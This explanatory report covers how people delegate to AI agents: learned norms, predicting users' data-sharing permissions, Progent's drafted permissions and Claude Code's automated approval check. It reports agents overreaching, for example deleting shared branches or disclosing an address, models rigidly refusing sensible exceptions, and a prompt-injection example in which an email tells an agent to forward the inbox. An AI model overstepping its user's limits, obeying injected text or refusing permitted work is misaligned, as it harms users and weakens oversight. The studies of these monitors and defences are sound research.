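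Agents can ask questions, as employees do, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues, many agents asked only after they had overreached. An employee still remembers the answer a month later, whereas an agent may lose it when its context fills up or a new session begins, unless the software saves it.

Employers can learn something about a new employee from the employee's questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input might likewise show how well its goals match the user's. They add that counting questions would not be enough, since a system could ask about harmless actions and stay silent about the ones the user would stop.

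Of the things people rely on when they delegate, agents come closest to having shared culture. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including advice columns, court decisions and complaints about bad employees. A current model should be able to predict that a person carrying boxes will walk around a vase. This is a good reply to the 2018 argument, which concerned systems that had little information beyond their reward. Models now learn in training many of the terms that developers would once have had to write down.

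A model that knows a norm may not act on it. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people in the US ten situations in which a policy seemed to forbid a sensible action. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Of the people who saw this price, 92.3% bought the flour. Models from 2024 and 2025 mostly refused to make such exceptions, however small. GPT-4o's explanation was that paying the extra cent could make the friend feel that their instructions had not been respected.

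In the garden example, a person told to water every day would probably skip a rainy day without being told. If a model follows the instruction literally, the owner has to write that exception down. Newer models may be more flexible, but an agent that treats spending limits as approximate may exceed one that the user meant exactly.

Further training brought the models closer to people. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues compared how often models and people refused each exception, and measured the average gap in percentage points:

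| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from one situation, tested on others | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The GPT-4o versions that learned from explanations needed only 50 examples each. The last row is the most encouraging for learned norms because it shows that a model can apply people's reasoning about flour to a different kind of policy, without anyone writing a new rule for each situation.

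But the models were learning how a group decides, and members of the group disagreed. When a customer lived 0.01 miles outside a delivery area, 59.6% of people approved the delivery. A model with only this figure would do best to approve every time, but it would still misjudge four people in ten. In the flour case, it would misjudge one person in 13, who might have had exactly $10 to spend.

General norms therefore save the most writing where nearly everyone agrees, as with the vase, and help much less with one person's exceptions. An agent that had learned the usual practice might well give a buyer the user's address, as Muse did. An assistant who had worked for that user for a year would be more likely to know that the user always meets buyers at a café.

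### The cost of saying what you want

Someone has to tell the agent about such exceptions, and Shahidi and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. The user may be unable to state their preferences fully or consistently, or the agent may misunderstand them. Both problems should be worse when more factors matter. A person selling a home mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about the commute, schools, noise, layout and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to delegate more readily when their preferences are simple, though they have not measured this.

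In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested how well people can instruct an agent even when they all want the same thing. Participants wrote instructions for both buying and selling agents, which bargained over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal at $20,000 would leave each side $2,000 better off. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked and earned a bonus based on how much their agents gained.

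Although the participants had the same goal, their results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of the instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent effectively "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of economic inequality.

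The experiment measured the quality of instructions in dollars, not the minutes people spent on them, but the two are related. An agent that fails to make a deal loses its user $2,000 compared with an even split. If an extra hour of work on the instructions prevented that loss, it would be worth far more than most people's hourly pay, though the same hour would be wasted on instructions for a $20 item.

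More detailed instructions can also be wrong. MIT Sloan describes an online negotiation contest from February 2025 in which many participants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. The participants knew what they wanted, but some chose a poor way to get it. An employer who told an experienced salesperson exactly how to talk to customers could make the same mistake.

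Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred style of bargaining. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

Each deal had a buyer and a seller, so the interviews took less than two minutes per purchase or sale, probably less time than haggling with a colleague. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, they were volunteers trading with coworkers, and the average deal was worth about $22, so a mistake could not hurt them much.

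Instructions about bargaining style had little effect. Sellers who requested aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher prices they had asked for in the interview. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This comparison isolated one aspect of style, while participants in the car experiment wrote a whole strategy, so the two results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. In both cases, users would do well to spend the time they have on what they want and what it is worth to them.

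The model made more difference. In two additional simulated markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. But participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had a different model in each market preferred their results with Haiku. A user who can't tell that an agent is getting worse deals has no reason to improve its instructions.

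One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had inferred his taste correctly from a short interview, but it did not know he didn't need another snowboard. A human assistant might have noticed the first one in his office or asked before buying, but the experiment did not allow the agents to ask.

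## Predicting what a user would permit

The agent that bought a second snowboard had correctly guessed its user's taste from an interview of less than ten minutes. If an agent could similarly predict how its user would answer an approval prompt, it would not need to show the prompt, and the user would not need to write a rule. During training, models learn norms that nearly everyone shares, such as walking around a vase. People differ more in which uses of their data they permit, so researchers have tried to predict each user's permissions from that user's past choices.

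### Why a list of private data is not enough

Most people want an agent to give their home address to a courier but not to a stranger, so sorting information into public and private is not enough to protect it. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which accounts for this. Under this theory, sharing information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on whose information it is, what kind it is, who receives it, and the terms and purpose of sharing it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

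A precise rule for sharing data has to specify the recipient and the purpose as well as the data. With 20 kinds of data, 30 recipients and 10 purposes, there are 6,000 combinations. At 10 seconds each, a user would need almost 17 hours to decide on them all, and most would never come up. A broad rule is quicker to write, but "never share my address" would also prevent the agent from getting a parcel delivered.

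Researchers first tried to predict permissions on smartphones, where software learned from a person's earlier answers whether they would let an Android app use their location or contacts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that these systems only had to handle a short, fixed list of resources. Notable studies of assistants built before language models covered just 15 types of data, whereas an agent has to handle new types as its user finds new uses for it.

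### What people chose to share

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 US adults online, dropped two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to train an imaginary personal assistant. The researchers had used a language model to help write 65 requests, such as retrieving last year's tax filing. The requests covered eight areas of life, 21 tools and 142 types of data. Each participant answered 20 permission questions. For each piece of data they could choose "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

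On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the data and "never share" for 10.7%. For the remaining 55.5%, they wanted to decide again next time. Yan's participants were more reluctant to commit and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. One likely reason is that each question about sharing named the data, the tool and the task, while each of Yan's four categories covered many different actions. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

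Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment but only 22.2% in finance. Their choices also varied by tool within a subject. For travel requests, they chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for calendar data but 17.8% of the time for files from a cloud drive, because the drive held documents such as passport scans and visas. Contextual integrity predicts such differences, and a single rule for travel would miss the difference between tools.

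Individuals were fairly consistent where little was at stake. About 85% of participants would either allow everything or refuse everything in entertainment and smart-home requests, compared with only 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. People also tended to agree with one another about harmless data such as music history, but they split almost evenly over account credentials.

### Two sources of evidence

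The prediction combines two methods. One is in-context learning, which means putting examples in a language model's prompt. Wu and colleagues gave o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, a list of a person's past decisions, each with the request, the tool and the data involved. They also included the person's age group, education, gender and answers to questions about AI and privacy. The model then predicted whether the person would share a new piece of data and output a confidence level. The model doesn't need retraining when a new type of data comes up.

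The other method is collaborative filtering, which shops and streaming services use to recommend products. The data can be pictured as a table with a row for each person and a column for each permission request. Each cell records "share" or "don't share", but most are blank because nobody has answered every request. If two people agreed on nine requests and one of them refused to give a tax program a social security number, the software would predict that the other would refuse too. The actual software learns such similarities from a network that links people to the requests they answered.

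The researchers combined the two by adding the most certain predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's text as further examples. These predictions covered 35% of the requests. Adding the less certain ones made the results worse.

The researchers tested the model on questions they had hidden from it. They counted only "always share" and "never share" answers and left out people who gave fewer than five such answers. That left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. The combined model predicted 85.1% of them correctly, compared with 84.4% for in-context learning alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. Using similar users' answers added little accuracy, but it reduced the proportion of refusals that the model wrongly overrode from 17.9% to 15.2%.

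Without any past decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, and a history of one to four requests raised this by 10.8 points, to 77.7%. The starting figure is worse than it sounds. People had chosen to share in 69.3% of the counted decisions, so a program that always shared would have been right more often. But all its mistakes would have been disclosures the user didn't want. The paper's error rates give the following numbers of mistakes in 100 decisions:

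| Past requests the model could see | Wrongly withheld | Wrongly shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 9.4 |
| 1–4 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| 2–8 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| 3–12 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| 4–16 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Any number, with a program that always shares | 0 | 30.7 |

One request usually involves several pieces of data, and the full history came to about 33 decisions per person. At 8 seconds per decision, a user could supply that history in less than five minutes, compared with two hours of writing in the receipts example. This makes W in the break-even formula negligible, so the value of prediction depends mainly on how its mistakes affect r and h.

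### A hundred decisions a week

Suppose an agent needs 100 decisions about sharing data each week and the model makes all of them. At 85% accuracy, about 15 are wrong. The user would want to share the data in 69 of the 100 cases. The model correctly identifies 85.2% of these (its recall), so it shares the data in 59 and wrongly withholds it in 10. Of all its decisions to share, 92.8% are right (its precision), so it shares the data in about 64 cases, including 5 where the user would have refused.

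| | Approval prompts | Minutes spent on prompts | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides everything | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| The model decides everything | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The model decides only when confident | 74 | 37 | 1 or 2 |

At half a minute per prompt, letting the model decide everything saves 50 minutes a week. If the user needs a minute to notice and correct each wrongly withheld item, the saving drops to 40 minutes. The 5 unwanted disclosures cancel that saving if each takes 8 minutes of the user's time on average. If prompts take only the 8 seconds that Yan measured, about 40 seconds per disclosure is enough to cancel it. Telling a shopping site about a hobby may well do less harm than that, but sending a bank account number to the wrong company would do far more, and five disclosures a week add up to 260 a year.

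The last row of the table uses the paper's other main result, an accuracy of 94.4% for confident predictions. These cover only 25.9% of requests, so the user still answers the other 74. This setting saves 13 minutes a week and is worthwhile as long as the user loses less than about 9 minutes per mistake on average. That limit falls to a little over 3 minutes when the model decides everything.

The user makes no mistakes in the first row only because the study counted each person's own answer as correct. The calculation also assumes the user wants all 100 decisions made for them. Participants asked to decide again for more than half of the data, and the researchers left those answers out of the test. An assistant that respected those requests would still show about 55 prompts a week and predict only the other 45 decisions.

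### Where the mistakes fall

The model's accuracy averaged 85% but varied widely between users. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of them, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one person it was 49%, about as good as tossing a coin. That person usually shared data for travel, health and smart-home requests but refused for finance, shopping and social ones. Wu and colleagues think the model applied the person's habits in one group of requests to the other. The users it predicted badly had also supplied less history, about nine requests instead of twelve.

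The differences between types of data were larger still. The model always predicted correctly whether a person would share hobbies and fitness goals, but it was right only 59.1% of the time about payment details. It refused to share payment details in 87.5% of the cases where the person would have agreed. An agent that can't use a payment card can't finish a purchase, so the user would have to step in for most orders. The model made the opposite error with employment details and travel history, sharing them in 28.6% of the cases where the person would have refused.

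Prediction works best on the data people care least about. For entertainment data, most people allow everything or refuse everything, so one standing rule would work nearly as well as prediction and take a few seconds to set. Wu and colleagues suggest excluding from prediction the types of data people disagree on most, including account credentials and bank details. The user would then need rules or prompts for the data where a mistake does the most damage.

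Smart-home requests had the lowest accuracy of any area, at 80.1%, even though users' answers to them were among the most consistent in the study. They involved only one tool, for controlling lights, so the low accuracy may be due to the small sample. A newer model than o3-mini might avoid some of these errors, but it would still have trouble with people whose choices follow no clear pattern.

### Letting a model draft the rule

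A model can also propose a rule and leave the decision to someone else. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) drafts a new set of permissions for every task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. From the request alone, the model drafts a rule that lets the agent search for Alice's email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted on the chat service Slack. The model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. This widens the rules, so it needs approval.
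3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name. This narrows the rules, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the software recognizes another widening and the user can refuse it.

Ordinary software, not a language model, checks every action against the rules and compares each draft with the previous one. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. In that test, every widening was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first draft and each widening,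 no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were widenings, so the reviewer had little to do after the first draft.

These tests measured protection against attackers and included no users with preferences about their own data. A rule drafted from the request "sell my keyboard" could easily let the agent send a buyer the pickup address, because the task seems to require it. Progent limits an agent to what the task needs, while Wu and colleagues' model predicts what the user would accept. A system could require both checks to pass before the agent shares anything.

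Progent's drafts apply to one task. An assistant can avoid more prompts by turning a user's decision into a lasting rule, but then it has to guess which other cases the decision covers. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing such designs and tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input made the agent considerably safer, AI help could make the decisions less tiring, and no assistant was best in every scenario.

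One of the six generalizes from a single answer, and Yan notes that this may produce a rule that doesn't fit later cases. Brigham and colleagues give the example of someone who writes to ask for the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. Suppose the user approves a request from a real cousin. If the assistant concludes that it may send the details to relatives, it will also send them to the next person who claims to be a cousin.

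Asking the user to confirm the proposed rule would help only if the user understood it. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Shahid, 2026) reports a pilot in which 20 people saved rules about what an assistant may do with its memory, and half were unsure or wrong about what their new rule would do. Shahid recommends showing contrasting examples, since a few well-chosen cases can identify a simple rule exactly. For the reunion, the preview might show that the agent would send the date to the user's sister but not to an unknown address. Checking four examples at 10 seconds each takes 40 seconds, and the user saves more time than that once the rule has replaced two half-minute prompts. Rules that depend on one another need more examples.

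*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) makes it easier to keep rules narrow. Each application arranges its data in levels, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and a permission names one level and one kind of action. A user can let an agent create events in October without letting it read or delete anything. According to Michael and Roesner, users can pick these permissions from a list or describe them in ordinary language. A dashboard shows the current permissions and lets the user remove them.

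### Small models that learn from reactions

An agent can learn what a user wants without collecting explicit answers. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attach a small statistical model to an agent and train it on one user's reactions. The agent's language model stays unchanged, so the method can be used even with a commercial model whose internals are secret.

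For each request, the small model chooses whether the agent should consult its memory, how it should look for missing information and how it should respond. It scores each combination by starting with a general default, subtracting a penalty for extra steps and adding an adjustment for the user. Afterwards, it receives a single number for how well the interaction went and revises the adjustment. Because the combinations share parts, a user who dislikes one unnecessary question will also get fewer questions in other kinds of task. Preferences stated at the start serve as initial evidence, which later reactions can outweigh.

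On a benchmark with four kinds of task, this raised a score for matching the user's preferences by 0.077, on a scale from −1 to 1, but did not measurably change how many tasks the agent completed. The preferences included how long the user liked answers to be, which is much safer to learn than what the user would permit.

The small model learns partly by trial and error, choosing options it is unsure about to see how the user reacts. This is harmless when the option is a longer answer, but testing a permission would mean, for example, disclosing someone's address to find out whether they object. Jin and colleagues therefore treat permissions and required confirmations as fixed limits, which the surrounding software applies before the model chooses an option. Their method can learn how often a user likes to hear from the agent, but someone still has to set the permissions.

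### Choices that are mistaken, outdated or missing

A model that learns from people's choices also learns their mistakes. When participants in the sharing study wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, they still shared it 38% of the time. A model that copied them would also overshare, and this would count as success in the accuracy figure. Roles that companies derive from activity logs preserve old mistakes for a similar reason. The paper also suggests that the prediction tests used only data the tasks needed. If so, they don't show whether the model would detect an agent's request for too much data.

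A separate check of what the task requires, like Progent's, would catch some of this without relying on the user's judgment, but it would not determine which of a person's choices the model should learn from. Yan's participants approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow, and they might stand by either answer. Past refusals are probably better evidence than past approvals, as in companies' access reviews. The sharing study offers some support for this, since more people chose "never share" at least once when the assistant asked for unnecessary data.

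Preferences also change. Wu and colleagues mention a user who stops trusting a company. In-context learning can adapt without retraining because the assistant adds each new decision to the list, and it could give recent decisions more weight. A handwritten rule would stay wrong until its author remembered to revise it.

But an assistant that stops asking also stops collecting the user's decisions. Since users notice false blocks more readily than missed harms, their corrections would push the assistant toward sharing more. It could avoid this by occasionally asking about a case where its prediction is confident. In the weekly example, asking about one in 20 of the 26 confident decisions would add about one prompt a week.

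An assistant has little or no history to help it predict whether a user would permit a rare action. For example, few people sell keyboards often enough for an assistant to learn how they like to meet buyers. Collaborative filtering can fill some of the gap by using other people's choices, but it can't make predictions for a type of data that nobody has answered questions about, and people agree least about sensitive data. Asking the user is better, and it takes little of their time because these actions are rare.

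The difficulty is getting the agent to recognize such a case. Salerno and colleagues found that people care whether they can undo an action, so one workable test may be for the agent to ask before doing anything that is both irreversible and new to this user. It then doesn't have to judge how serious the action is. Sharing data would nearly always count as irreversible.

### Inspecting and correcting a learned norm

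A model that predicts what a user would permit gives the user no written rule to read and change, such as "never send my tax return to anyone." If the model withholds a driver's license number, the cause may be an earlier refusal, the user's age group or the habits of other people who gave similar answers. Li and colleagues add that a probabilistic prediction cannot guarantee that a critical limit will hold. All 16 people who tried their program, ConLeash, trusted it more than letting a language model give consent for them.

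Shahid's pilot showed that written rules are less transparent than they appear. Some learned norms are easier to correct than others. In-context learning works from a readable list of past decisions, so an assistant could show the user the decisions most like the current one and let them delete any that were mistaken. Collaborative filtering represents the similarities it learns as long rows of numbers, which a user could not usefully edit. Since collaborative filtering added less than one percentage point of accuracy for people with a full history, an assistant could rely on it at first and drop it once the user had made enough decisions.

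The user can also set a few absolute limits that the model cannot change. Progent lets users write permanent rules that no drafted rule can override, and ConLeash enforces prohibitions in the same way. A user might spend ten minutes forbidding the agent to send identity documents or account passwords to anyone, then let a model predict their other decisions. Even if the model got one decision in seven wrong, the agent could not send anyone a passport scan.

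## Approval prompts and the automated check that replaced them in Claude Code

Wu and colleagues tested their predictions on survey answers, so no agent acted on the predictions. Anthropic has let a model take over most approval decisions in Claude Code, a working product in which an agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The agent used to ask before most of these actions, but in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on most subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new versions now start with the check on every plan, although users can switch back to prompts.

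### What the prompts cost

Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so even careful users would have approved nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They may often have wanted a different approach rather than seen a danger, but they evidently read plans more closely than prompts.

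Anthropic estimates that approval prompts required users to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Yan measured 8 seconds per prompt, and at that rate 100 prompts take about 13 minutes. A user who refuses three of them spends more than 4 minutes on prompts for each refusal, which could be worthwhile if the refusals prevented serious damage.

The prompts also led people to remove their own protection. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that permitted almost as much, such as one allowing any Python program. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either nearly all or about half of the rule writers had limits this loose. A quarter of interactive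 sessions began with prompts turned off.

These rules took seconds to write and reduced the number of prompts (*a* in the break-even formula), but they raised the expected loss (*h*). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. The paper examined only cases of harm, so it doesn't measure how often automatic approval goes wrong.

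*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced ones, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been supervising the work as a whole instead of approving each step.

A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic added one that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and blocks internet access by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that it reduced prompts by 84%, which would leave 16 of the 100 in the example. But Anthropic describes the sandbox as high-maintenance because users have to configure it for each new capability.

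### How the automated check works

Anthropic introduced the check in March 2026 as an option called auto mode. It works in four steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own standing rules, but suspends those broad enough to permit almost anything.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, where programmers can usually reverse a change.
3. A separate model judges most other actions, such as running shell commands or sending data over the internet. It compares each one with what the user asked for and with a general list of criteria. A quick first judgment leans toward blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this flags.
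4. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to showing prompts.

For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete branches from a shared server. The check would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the deletion could be permanent. A specific request to delete those branches from the server would have authorized the deletion.

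The model doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to approve a harmful action. It does read limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to upload code. However, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that compaction can remove such a message, as it removed Yue's instruction about her inbox. Users who need a guarantee therefore need an enforced rule.

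### Who writes the limits

The check combines written criteria with the model's learned judgment. Anthropic writes the criteria once for everyone. In March, they included more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as permanently destroying data, turning off security logs and changing other people's work. Like Kaplow's standards, the criteria have to be interpreted in each case, and here the model does that.

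Users can add a few lines of their own, mainly to list the servers and services their organization trusts. Most organizations need only this list. Anthropic advises writing the lines "the way you would describe your infrastructure to a new engineer". Claude Code can also draft them from the project's files and the commands the agent has recently run, so the user only has to review them.

Anthropic also does most of the upkeep. At least seven releases have added kinds of action to block, and others have loosened the criteria. For example, the check used to block direct uploads to the main version of a project's code but now normally allows them. Users who keep the built-in list get these changes automatically.

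Suppose Anthropic spends 10,000 hours a year on the criteria and a million people use them. That is 36 seconds of work per user. If each user instead spent two hours a year writing similar rules, the total would be two million hours. Digital benefited from similar scale when it used one set of configuration rules for thousands of orders.

A single list won't suit everyone, though. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same 125 actions by coding agents in each role. It labeled 87 actions safe as a pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as a cautious one. People might differ less than these simulated reviewers, but some users will still find Anthropic's criteria too strict and others too loose.

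### Four false blocks in a thousand actions

Anthropic tested the check in March on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work with Claude Code. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. The quick first judgment alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, so the slower reasoning removed most of the false blocks.

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly block four of 1,000 harmless actions. Clearing those blocks would take the user 8 minutes at two minutes each, though the agent often finds another way without the user's help. Approving all 1,000 actions by hand would take more than two hours at 8 seconds each. The real saving would be smaller because Claude Code never asked about some actions, such as reading files in the project.

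The check did less well with harmful actions. It missed 17%, or about nine, of the 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It might treat a general request to tidy something up as consent to a drastic way of doing so, or apply an earlier approval to a later action.

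Anthropic concluded that the check was a large improvement for people who had turned approval prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully read every prompt. In March, it was still unclear how many people read them that carefully.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published a trial that measured how well people review commands. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code on projects set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage.

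The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Both judged the same commands, so the result does not depend on which people used which system.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. To stop those six, the testers would have had to answer all the other prompts too.

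The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous commands at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, that could explain part of the drop.

Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they had learned from previous work that prompts are nearly always harmless, or they didn't care much about a project that wasn't theirs. Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, but they blocked a much larger share of overreach, probably because the overreach came up often and was easy to understand.

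To compare the time each approach takes using the trial's results, suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and letting it through loses the user 500 minutes. Suppose also that each false block takes two minutes to clear, and that every action would need a prompt without the automated check.

| Minutes per 1,000 actions | Prompts or false blocks | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 500 | 500 |
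| User approves every action | 133 | 432 | 565 |
| Automated check | 8 | 55 | 63 |

With these figures, approving every action is worse than having no limits. The prompts take 133 minutes and prevent only 68 minutes of expected loss. They would save time overall only if a dangerous action lost the user more than about 16 hours. If users were more careful with their own code and caught half of the dangerous actions, the total would fall to 383 minutes, which is still about six times the total for the check.

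This comparison uses the false-block rate from March and the miss rate from August, and Anthropic may have changed the check in between. With the March miss rate of 17%, the check's total rises to 93 minutes.

The trial comes from the company that sells the check, which had a good reason to publish a favorable result. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily believed that the check was better than constant approval prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, and preferred to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. The sandbox also works with auto mode, so users can combine the two approaches.

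In Yan's experiment, by contrast, automated review did no better than having the user approve each action, because the reviewer left decisions about overreach to the user. Claude Code's check normally blocks overreaching actions without asking the user.

### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the users had agreed to let Anthropic analyze their data. A model rated the severity of any harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a database in daily use was a 7. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

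Among flagged sessions, serious harm (rated 7 or higher and not explicitly requested) occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Ordinary sessions should have much lower rates.

Users in this comparison chose how to supervise the agent rather than being randomly assigned a method, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to systems in daily use. If people followed that advice, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two methods protected equally well. The result is consistent with the trial, but it is weak evidence on its own.

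Among companies on Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. These users weren't randomly assigned, so people who already produced a lot of code may have been the first to switch. Pull requests also vary in size, from a corrected typo to a month's work. In an eight-hour day, 25% more output would equal two extra hours of work, far more than the 13 minutes it takes to answer 100 prompts. If the gain is real, most of it must come from agents continuing to work while their users are away.

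Gusto, a payroll software company, reported that the check had blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce at least one block in about 10% of 26-action sessions, even if the agent never tried anything harmful. Someone would have to look at what the check stopped to tell useful blocks from false ones.

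### A game in which people did better

In a browser game by Alex Wauters, players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed about a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

The main reason is probably that about 34% of the commands in the game were threats. Players knew they were looking for threats and had little reason to assume that a command was harmless. The testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, without warning, while trying to get other work done. The players had also chosen to play a game about security. The time limit, however, would have made them miss more.

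The trial is closer to everyday use, where threats are rare and unannounced, while the game gives a better idea of how well people can recognize a threat when they are looking for one. Even then, players had trouble with commands that looked routine. The most-missed command appeared to run an ordinary analysis, and 64.7% of players approved it, although a log just above the prompt showed that it would also send data to an outside server.

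Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete a folder of temporary output that it could easily recreate. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A person at that limit would block 200 of 1,000 harmless actions, compared with four for the automated check in March. Wauters found that players missed more threats toward the end of a game. They may have been rushing to finish rather than getting tired.

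### When more prompts make people less safe

If attention runs out, a guardrail that asks about everything may protect less than one that asks selectively. Turan explored this with a simulation. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person, while the rest go ahead. The person is completely reliable for the first C reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With l as the number of reviews so far,

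reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

A person with a capacity C of 25 is therefore 60% reliable after 45 reviews and 20% reliable after 65. The program lets dangerous actions through without review if it sends this person too few, but if it sends too many, the person is already tired when the dangerous ones arrive. Safety is greatest somewhere in between, so a graph of safety against the share of actions reviewed is shaped like an upside-down U.

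| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue without measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only what would follow if the assumption were true. About two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous or at least needed approval, but most actions in everyday work are harmless, so the safest share to review there should be much lower.

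Anthropic's testers became less reliable as prompts accumulated, as in the simulation, but they started out catching about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 100%. Showing them fewer prompts in a session might have prevented the fall to 5%, but with that change alone they would still have missed most dangerous commands. People might pay more attention if prompts were rare for months at a time, but the trial was too short to test this.

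### Out of practice

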